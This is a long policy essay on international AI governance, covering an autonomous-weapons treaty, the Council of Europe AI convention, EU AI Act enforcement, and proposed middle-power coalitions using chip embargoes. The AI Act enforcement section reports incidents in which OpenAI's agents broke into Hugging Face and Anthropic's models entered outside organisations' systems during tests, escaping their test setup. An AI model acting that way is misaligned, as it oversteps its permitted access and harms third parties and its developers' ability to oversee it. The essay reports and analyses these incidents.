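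Demand for autonomous weapons is growing, unlike demand for the landmines and cluster munitions that holdouts gave up, so a separate treaty would probably do little to slow the Russian, American or Chinese programmes in the next few years. It could do more among countries that have not yet bought such weapons, and it would shrink the export market if enough of them joined. It is uncertain whether they would, because most of the countries at A Coruña would not endorse even a voluntary text.

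### Armies and AI developers

A treaty on autonomous weapons would govern what armies use in war, whereas an agreement on frontier AI safety would govern how companies build general models used mostly by civilians. Governments command their armies directly, and a weapons treaty could build on the laws of war. But it would be harder to verify, because many manufacturers can put targeting software on a cheap drone. Inspectors checking a frontier AI agreement would know where to look, because only a few companies have the huge data centres needed to train the most capable models.

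Armies also buy general-purpose models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous weapons until it could be sure the weapons would not hit civilians or friendly troops. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. The same day, the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI. American forces were reportedly still using Anthropic's Claude in Iran hours later because it was built into their planning system. OpenAI's head of national security said its contract kept the models in the cloud so that nobody could build them directly into weapons.

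Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and the work went to a competitor, although the competitor set a limit of its own. A rule binding every supplier would have kept the Pentagon from switching to a more willing one. But the companies and their customer were all American, so a treaty among other states could not have imposed that rule.

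## European AI rules and the developers that do not sign

European governments have tried two ways of making AI rules that could reach American companies. They weakened a treaty until the United States was willing to sign it, and the EU passed a law that applies to anyone who sells AI in Europe, whether or not the seller's government agrees.

### A treaty that made room for the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began negotiating a binding AI treaty in 2022. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires members to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, draws on interviews to describe the main dispute, over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The European Commission wanted it to cover them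 unless a state opted out. The United States, an observer at the talks, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and contractors acting for them. In January 2024, the United States and allies including Canada, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

The Americans mostly won. A member has to apply the convention to its own authorities, but for private companies it must declare whether it will apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, called this "a significant loophole". Companies had stopped worrying well before then. Hoxtell notes that their attendance at the talks dropped considerably after a full draft appeared in July 2023.

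The treaty's other large exemption, for national security, came from the European side. The United States had wanted the treaty to cover security uses, partly to keep out countries such as China that would never accept the obligation.

The concession on companies attracted signatures. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified the convention, in May 2026. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

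The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but has not ratified it. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that in February 2025 the Trump administration refused to sign even the non-binding statement of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation. A year later, in New Delhi, the administration rejected global governance of AI, so ratification looks very unlikely under this president. If a later president ratified the treaty, the United States could still apply "other measures" of its own choosing to its companies.

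Insisting on company coverage would probably not have brought American companies under the convention, because Biden's negotiators had no law from Congress that would have let them promise it. The EU also gave up little, because it was about to bind the companies itself. People in countries without a law like the EU's lost the most. Of the three parties and signatories that have made declarations, Norway will apply the full convention to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures.

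In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, Javadi drew the opposite lesson for future UN talks, that a binding treaty with fewer members would be better than a weak one the great powers could accept.

### What the AI Act asks of the most capable models

Like the International Criminal Court, the EU claims authority over foreigners based on what they do on its members' territory. As the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web, "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator’s reach". Foreign developers must appoint a representative in the EU.

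The law sorts models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train them. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the two main thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations that can generate text, images, audio or video generally counts as general-purpose. Its developer must document how it works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, the Commission may classify the model as posing "systemic risk". The developer then has further duties:

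- It must tell the Commission about the model while still developing it.
- It must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
- It must keep the model secure.

The code of practice turns these general duties into specific steps. The European Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed all of it, including the French developer Mistral and most of the leading American developers. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the other chapters for "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said it created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

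A company that refuses to sign the code has the same legal obligations as one that signs, but the Commission treats it differently. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that signatories get more trust, while a company outside the code can expect more requests for information and has to answer them in more detail. The maximum fines are the same. A company therefore gains much less by refusing to sign the code than it would by staying out of a treaty. Meta kept its freedom to argue about methods but accepted closer attention from the regulator.

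### Chinese developers

No Chinese company has signed the code, and Chinese developers have said much less about it than Meta did. Those that offer models in Europe have the same legal duties as other developers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that in August 2026 the Commission sent information requests to companies in Asia as well as Europe and the United States, but did not publish their names.

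European regulators can remove a Chinese product from the market. Italy's privacy authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, days after it became popular. Open-weight models are harder to remove because a withdrawal order does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. The AI Act exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

The compute threshold can also miss an efficient developer. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model behind its breakthrough:

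6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a third of the threshold for the stricter duties. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, and newer Chinese models are probably larger. But a fixed threshold will cover fewer capable models as training becomes more efficient.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year and until then could only ask developers to cooperate. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave the Commission access to its Mythos model in June 2026, after months of requests.

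Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has had four main powers, which Christoph sets out in order of severity:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code.
3. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
4. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

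A company with a model on the European market can be fined just for refusing to provide information or blocking an evaluation. The Commission imposes these fines itself, whereas national regulators do most of the enforcing under European privacy law, and some have been slow.

The AI Office still prefers to talk first. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice". Only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they have to keep up with several of the world's richest companies.

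By the end of August 2026 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright. The AI Office's first hard cases were that summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

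*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. It also relays the Commission's response that it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies. Both companies signed the full code, so signing has not protected them from scrutiny. Meta had disclosed a hacking incident too, but the December reports named only the two signatories.

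### Whether a test falls outside the law

OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious legal defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Both companies' incidents happened during tests. If the exclusion covers those tests, as it appears to, the Commission may have no case, regardless of how alarming the incidents were.

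Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the developer of a model that qualifies as general-purpose has duties from the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). The code is not itself law, but by signing it OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if those risks are acceptable. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

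The two positions may be compatible for a model that later goes on sale. The Commission could then ask whether the developer had managed the risks properly during development, including in tests. But if a model hacked into another company's systems and its developer never released it, the law would not cover the model because it would not have been sold in Europe.

The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. European countries can prosecute computer crimes against victims on their territory without using the AI Act, but only after the damage is done. Prosecutors would also find it hard to show criminal intent when a company's model broke out of a test by itself.

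### What developers changed, and where

EU rules tend to spread abroad, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". This can happen because companies may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make separate products, or because other governments copy the rules. European privacy law had spread in both ways. In their 2022 forecast, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively expected parts of the AI Act to spread too, most of all among large American companies with systems the Act calls "high-risk", such as software for screening job applicants.

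The paper's most likely case has not been tested because the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The paper was also written before ChatGPT came out, when the draft law contained little about general-purpose models. The paper's broader argument can be compared with what model developers have done since.

Some changes do seem likely to spread beyond Europe. Anthropic announced that future Claude models would put an invisible watermark in their text to comply with the AI Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). If it does this for every user, Americans will get a feature that no American law requires. OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data online, where anyone can read them, but they may not contain much. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial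 developers had given only broad descriptions, without naming specific sources.

Meta's behaviour is more mixed. In July 2026, a year after refusing to sign the code, it said it would adopt watermarking and transparency tools and work with the AI Office on compliance. These are some of the changes that signatories made, which suggests the law influenced Meta more than the code did.

Meta has also withheld models from Europe. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of unpredictable regulation. The terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred European companies and residents from using its multimodal models directly but allowed them to use products that others built with them. Meta's main dispute at the time was with privacy regulators, over training on Europeans' posts, so the AI Act was at most part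 of the reason. Meta released the same models on schedule elsewhere. European law therefore affected who could use them, but there is no sign it changed how Meta built them.

Other developers may release their models in Europe later. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expects some advanced models to reach Europe a few weeks later than elsewhere, while companies finish compliance work. Such delays limit the spread of European rules. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so a rule that affects training has a good chance of spreading. Rules that affect only a licence, a launch date or an app setting are less likely to spread, because companies can vary these by country at almost no cost.

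The Thomson Reuters Foundation has gathered broader data on corporate governance. It found that 47% of the companies that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, as Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports. This sounds like a large effect, but few companies cite the Act at all. The study covered 2,973 companies:

- 13% had a formal AI governance framework.
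- 53% of those companies cited the AI Act.
- 47% of the companies citing it were based outside the EU.

Multiplying the three numbers gives about 3% of the sample, or fewer than 100 companies. Many of them probably sell in Europe and have to follow the law anyway. Citing a law in a disclosure is also much easier than changing a product.

Governments have copied the Act less than its drafters hoped. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed similar laws and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Siegmann and Anderljung were partly right about companies, mostly where a change was cheap or hard to confine to Europe. The idea that other governments would follow has less support so far.

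### American threats and European delays

The United States has objected to European technology law for years, and under President Trump it has attached penalties to its objections:

- In April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the AI code of practice.
- In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that hurt American companies.
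- In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.
- In December 2025, after the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies, including Mistral. The State Department barred five Europeans from the country, among them Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms.
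- In July 2026 Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google about $1 billion under its competition rules for digital markets.

Most of this concerned older laws on platforms and competition. The first AI Act fine on an American company would probably provoke a similar response. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, has warned that the administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

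The EU has loosened parts of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and easing other duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *The New Rules of AI* (2025). This does not show that American pressure worked, because Europeans had many reasons of their own to want changes. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had already called the rules "confusing" and asked for a pause, according to The Star's *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025). In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay. The technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. Governments also wanted more time. In comments on the proposal collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland asked others to consider a German suggestion to extend the deadline for setting up national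 supervisors.

The EU's choice of which rules to delay also fits these domestic motives better than it fits American pressure. It delayed the high-risk rules, which affect European banks, employers and manufacturers. The rules for the most capable models, which matter most to the American frontier developers, became enforceable on schedule in August 2026. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please the United States, it would more likely have delayed those. American pressure may have added to the general enthusiasm for simpler rules, but it is hard to find a specific change it caused in the model rules.

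It could have more influence over whether the Commission imposes fines. The absence of a fine after four months means little, since the Commission took two years to fine X after opening its case. A better test will come if the Commission finds that OpenAI or Anthropic broke the law. It could then accept binding promises from the company and close the case without a fine. That might be sensible regulation, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from giving in to a threat.

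### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act's strongest sanction is to take a model off the European market. This matters a great deal to a company that wants European customers, but much less if the company doesn't sell its most valuable model. Developers often use a new model themselves before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. A developer could also keep a model for internal use permanently, for example to help design its successors.

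The AI Act does not specify whether it covers a developer's internal use of its own AI systems. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that it often does. The Act covers a developer that supplies an AI system for its "own use in the Union", which could include giving an internal system to engineers in Dublin. It also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU.

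One objection is that the Act refers to putting "systems" into service, but only to placing "models" on the market. Pistillo answers that a company rarely uses a bare model. It builds the model into a system with tools and permissions, and under the Act's explanatory text that can count as placing the model on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. On Pistillo's narrow reading, this exemption would not cover research aimed at a commercial product, such as the company's next model.

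This is a reasonable reading, but no court has tested it, and each argument still needs some connection with Europe.

| Where the developer uses the model | How far the AI Act reaches |
|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | Clearly covered: the Commission can inspect it, order changes or recall it |
| In testing, before a release in the EU | Disputed: the Commission applies duties from pre-training, while the Act excludes testing before release |
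| Internally, by staff in the EU | Probably covered on Pistillo's reading, unless it is only for scientific research |
| Internally, outside the EU, with no output used there | No clear basis in the Act |

A developer could avoid the law by keeping its best model from its European staff, at some inconvenience, and continuing to sell weaker models in Europe. The Commission could still use the company's European business as leverage, since fines depend on worldwide turnover, but it would first need to show that the company had broken a duty.

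A developer's home government does not have this difficulty. California, home to most of the leading American developers, passed a law in 2025 that requires large ones to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The US government can also block the export of American models to Europe. The EU can bar a model from its market, but it cannot make the United States allow an export. Bertuzzi writes that in the summer of 2026, American export controls led to the withdrawal of an Anthropic model based on Mythos because of concerns about its cyber capabilities.

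## Plans for an AI coalition that starts without the United States and China

The EU can keep an American model off the European market, but it has little power over one that its developer uses only internally. To change how companies build AI, other countries would have to withhold something developers need, such as advanced chips, most of which come from outside the United States and China. Several researchers have therefore worked out how middle powers might use trade, as the ozone treaty did, to limit AI development in the two countries that lead it.

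### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed plan is a proposed treaty against superintelligence that assumes neither superpower will cooperate at first. It is based on the argument that middle powers cannot seriously compete in a race to superintelligence, and that none of them can stop the race alone. On this view, unless they act together, each can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner lets it keep its independence.

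Members would agree not to pursue superintelligence and would accept checks on their own AI research. Most of the plan concerns countries that stay out:

- Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to them, and imports of AI services from them.
- If an outsider pursued dangerous AI research, members would add penalties in steps, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
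- Each step would match a red line that members had agreed in advance. All of them would act together, so that the target could not easily single one out for retaliation.
- In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Until then, a country could declare its support without paying for sanctions or provoking a superpower. The hope is that each new member would then make it more expensive to stay out, until one superpower joined to put the other at a disadvantage.

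Nordhaus's climate club relies on similar reasoning, but its tariff would earn its members money. A chip embargo immediately costs the seller money, so each member would have a reason to leave the embargo to the others.

The self-defence clause is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Governments have long disagreed about whether this covers an imminent attack, but training a model is not an attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying it would produce nuclear weapons, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The coalition's threat would also be hard to believe, because it would be aimed at two nuclear-armed states, and Germany or India would be very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Texas. The clause would therefore add little pressure, and it could put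 off governments that might have accepted the trade rules.

### Which countries would be enough

The International Monetary Fund put world GDP at about $117 trillion in 2025, and the UN put world population at about 8.2 billion. The treaty would therefore need members with a combined GDP of about $23.4 trillion and a combined population of about 1.65 billion to take effect. The table uses rounded 2025 figures, with GDP at market exchange rates. "Rich democracies" means the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand.

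| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Meets both thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 18% | 5% | No |
| Rich democracies | 32% | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Mexico | 9% | 34% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Rich democracies with Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines | 37% | 21% | Yes |

Rich democracies cannot start the treaty on their own. They easily meet the GDP requirement but fall more than 850 million people short of the population requirement, and adding Taiwan's 23 million would hardly help. India could close the gap alone, but without India they would need several large developing countries to join.

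India would therefore have something like the bargaining power that Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol. India has not joined the bans on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons, or the International Criminal Court, so it seems unlikely to support a far more confrontational treaty. It might want money or technology in return for joining, as it did before joining the ozone treaty.

A bigger problem is that neither threshold measures power over AI. The Netherlands and Taiwan each have roughly 1% of world GDP and 0.2% of world population, but they matter more to the chip supply than any other potential members. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and the coalition would then have Dutch chipmaking machines but hardly any factories making advanced chips. The ozone treaty's threshold was based on consumption of the chemicals it restricted.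 An AI treaty could similarly require members to control a given share of advanced chip production, although this would let Taiwan or South Korea block it by staying out.

### Certified countries and the Manchester Compact

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and eleven co-authors, proposed a less aggressive system. A new international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and check whether each country's government enforced them. It would certify countries rather than companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips and other inputs.

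The plan is partly modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments supervise their airlines. This arrangement has a political advantage over sending international inspectors into private companies, because each government inspects its own companies. It could also suit a country that dislikes the coalition but already regulates its developers well. But a certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator behind it. The plan also leaves out military AI.

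The import ban would be very hard to apply. If an engineer in Ohio uses an American model to design a car part, the finished part may show no trace of it. The parties to the ozone treaty gave up on banning goods made with CFCs for the same reason. People already use AI in so much ordinary work that a strict ban would cover a large share of American exports, while a narrow one would exempt most of them. The superintelligence treaty's limit on AI services is easier to enforce because customs officers don't have to determine how a product was made.

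Britain's plan relies on persuading the superpowers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain would negotiate during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers report incidents quickly and are open with governments and the public about risks.
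3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The G20 includes both the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block or weaken the compact. Britain has not proposed a penalty for countries that refuse. The guardrails resemble promises leading developers have already made, although the details will depend on standards Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish for discussion.

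Britain is better placed than most middle powers to act without an agreement, because Google DeepMind is based in London. But the government wants an international deal before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A shared standard would keep British companies from facing stricter rules than their rivals, but waiting for one makes British law depend on what the United States and China will accept.

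### What members could withhold

Potential members are strongest in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC uses those machines to make nearly all the leading AI processors, including Nvidia's, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory these processors use, while Micron, an American company, makes most of the rest. Japan supplies chemicals and equipment that advanced factories need.

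These supplies would run out at very different speeds. The timings below are rough, since companies do not publish all their stocks.

| What members withhold | Main source | When American developers would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to months, as stocks ran down |
| Finished AI processors | Taiwan | Within about six months, once chips already in production had arrived |
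| Repairs and parts for chipmaking machines | Netherlands and Japan | Months, as American factories lost output |
| New lithography machines | Netherlands | A year or more |
| Customers for AI services | Any large market | The same quarter |

A chip embargo would slow the growth of the most capable AI long before it reduced anyone's existing computing capacity. Data centres already in use would keep running, because their processors can last for years. A developer could keep training models in them, and might free up more computing power by selling less of it to outside customers.

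The embargo would also hurt the companies carrying it out, possibly more than the companies it targets. About 70% of TSMC's revenue in 2024 came from customers in North America, and more than 60% of SK Hynix's came from the United States. A government is unlikely to ask its most important company to give up most of its sales unless it believes the alternative is catastrophic. ASML is less exposed, since the United States accounted for about 16% of its 2024 sales.

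China accounted for a larger share of ASML's sales, about 36%, but it already faces many of the restrictions a coalition might impose. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines there, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew an export licence that expired in 2019. American rules also limit sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. A coalition could still withhold older machines and repairs. This would probably slow Chinese chipmakers, though it would also give them another reason to replace foreign suppliers.

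The members' other source of pressure is their customers. Company filings show how much the largest American technology companies earn abroad:

| Company and period | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2024 | 49% | Europe, Middle East and Africa 29%; Asia-Pacific 16%; other Americas 6% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 51% | 49% |
| Meta, 2024 | 38%, including Canada | Asia-Pacific 27%; Europe 23%; rest of world 11% |

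These shares exaggerate what a ban on AI services could cost Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. Google Cloud, which sells Alphabet's AI models to businesses along with ordinary computing, brought in about 12% of Alphabet's revenue in 2024. If 29% of that came from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the same share as for the whole company, losing all of it would cost Alphabet about 3.6% of its revenue:

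0.12 × 0.29 ≈ 0.035, or 3.6% before rounding

OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed because selling access to AI is their main business. Chinese developers are harder to hurt this way. Many of their models are open-weight, so a company in a member country could run one on its own computers without buying a service from China.

### What the United States and China could do in return

Under American export rules, a foreign company may need a US licence to sell goods it made with American technology. In 2020 the United States used these rules to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers still depend on American equipment and design software, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. The United States could therefore disrupt the factories the coalition hoped to use against it.

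It would have good reason not to go that far, because American developers need what those factories make. More likely, it would put pressure on the governments involved, using tariffs or the defence guarantees that South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands rely on. Taiwan has no formal guarantee, but it depends on American weapons and would hope for American help if China invaded. The places that control the most important parts of the chip supply are therefore among the least able to defy Washington.

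The United States can also withhold models, which takes effect immediately. It lifted its export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, on 30 June 2026, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A European Commission spokesperson said then that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", although the Commission needed the US government's goodwill because it was trying to get access to Mythos.

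A coalition that cut itself off from both American and Chinese AI would have no equivalent systems to replace them. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada build general-purpose models, but Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, estimate that both companies train with less computation than California's threshold for a frontier model. Every day, members' hospitals, banks and cyber defenders would have to work with weaker systems than their competitors and attackers used, whether or not the embargo was slowing anyone down.

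China has other ways to respond. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factories, and within weeks carmakers were short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. Nexperia makes cheap, basic chips, so a dispute over AI processors might go differently. But the episode shows how quickly a superpower can disrupt a middle power's industries by withholding something they need.

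Members of the superintelligence treaty would promise to act together to prevent this sort of pressure. That may not work, because the United States could offer each member a separate deal, as it did to members of the International Criminal Court. Early defectors would get the best terms. The plan's defenders acknowledge this problem and suggest very heavy penalties for defecting, but those penalties would also give cautious governments a reason not to join. The defenders put more faith in persuading leaders that superintelligence threatens their own countries' survival, even if an ally builds it.

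### Washington and Beijing compete for members

The superpowers are already building their own AI groups. The American one, Pax Silica, aims to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models and to reduce reliance on China. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that 35 countries also signed a broader American declaration on AI opportunity in June. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who announced the declaration, called efforts to build home-grown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive".

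China's group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (相, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*). A month later it had 38 members, according to the South China Morning Post, as cited in ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). The organisation promotes China's open-weight models and each country's right to choose its own path, but it does not limit how anyone builds AI.

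The United States has nevertheless prepared to punish countries that join it. In *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, Martina (2026) reported for Reuters on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of the American declaration that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official confirmed that countries joining both groups would lose their place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, was the only country known to have joined both.

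The State Department's letter was an unsent draft when Reuters saw it, and officials could still have changed it. Because it responded to a Chinese organisation, it is only indirect evidence of how the United States would treat a safety coalition led by a country such as Canada. But the draft did not mention China, and its wording could easily cover a treaty that required members to stop selling chips to American companies. If the United States threatens to exclude countries for joining an organisation that restricts nothing, it would probably react more strongly to a chip embargo.

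The threat might also push some governments towards a third group. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who advises companies on political risk, warned that many governments are already wary of depending too much on the United States. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he asked whether they should bet on Trump policies that "might not have staying power". But so far, Washington's partners have mostly kept their options open. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in June, just as the United States was restricting their access to its best models. A Cohere executive told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

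### What twenty middle powers have enacted

A coalition would need national laws to carry out its rules, and few middle powers have much existing law to build on. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, that host no frontier developer. They read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals as of 30 July 2026 and recorded each provision on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions or serious incident reporting.

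Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of those four areas, so most of these governments are aware of the problem. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions covered how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement usually begins only after somebody has misused it. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

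A treaty against superintelligence would require laws that stop dangerous capabilities before anyone can use them. Many middle powers might sign simply because they have no frontier developers to restrict, just as only countries without nuclear weapons have joined the nuclear ban treaty. Whether members cut off chip sales or gave up American AI services would be a better test of their commitment than signing.

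The policy researcher Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers should try to restrain frontier developers at all. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, delays and fragile political support have weakened the EU's AI Act, and international agreements cannot bind an American government that considers control over its own AI development a strategic necessity. Governments could once regulate foreign technology companies without much political attention, but no longer can. Leicht thinks efforts to restrain developers now do more harm than good, and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

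This is a strong argument against expecting national rules to change how an American company trains its models. It is less persuasive about chip supplies, which give the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea influence that rules on AI use do not. Schwab and colleagues also find gaps that governments could fill without a treaty. For example, almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. Giving them that power would help a government decide which AI systems to allow into its hospitals and power stations, though it would not stop a laboratory in California from building them.

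### Whether the superpowers have to come first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, believes an agreement needs American and Chinese leadership. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty with those two countries as the first members of its governing council. It would work as follows:

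1. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. DeepSeek's V3 would have been over the limit.
2. They would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
3. They would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and require any group of more than 16 leading processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored facility.
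4. They would restrict research that could make AI much more capable without more chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. A coalition without either superpower would not gain that time directly, because its members are already behind, so it could help only by changing what the two leading countries do.

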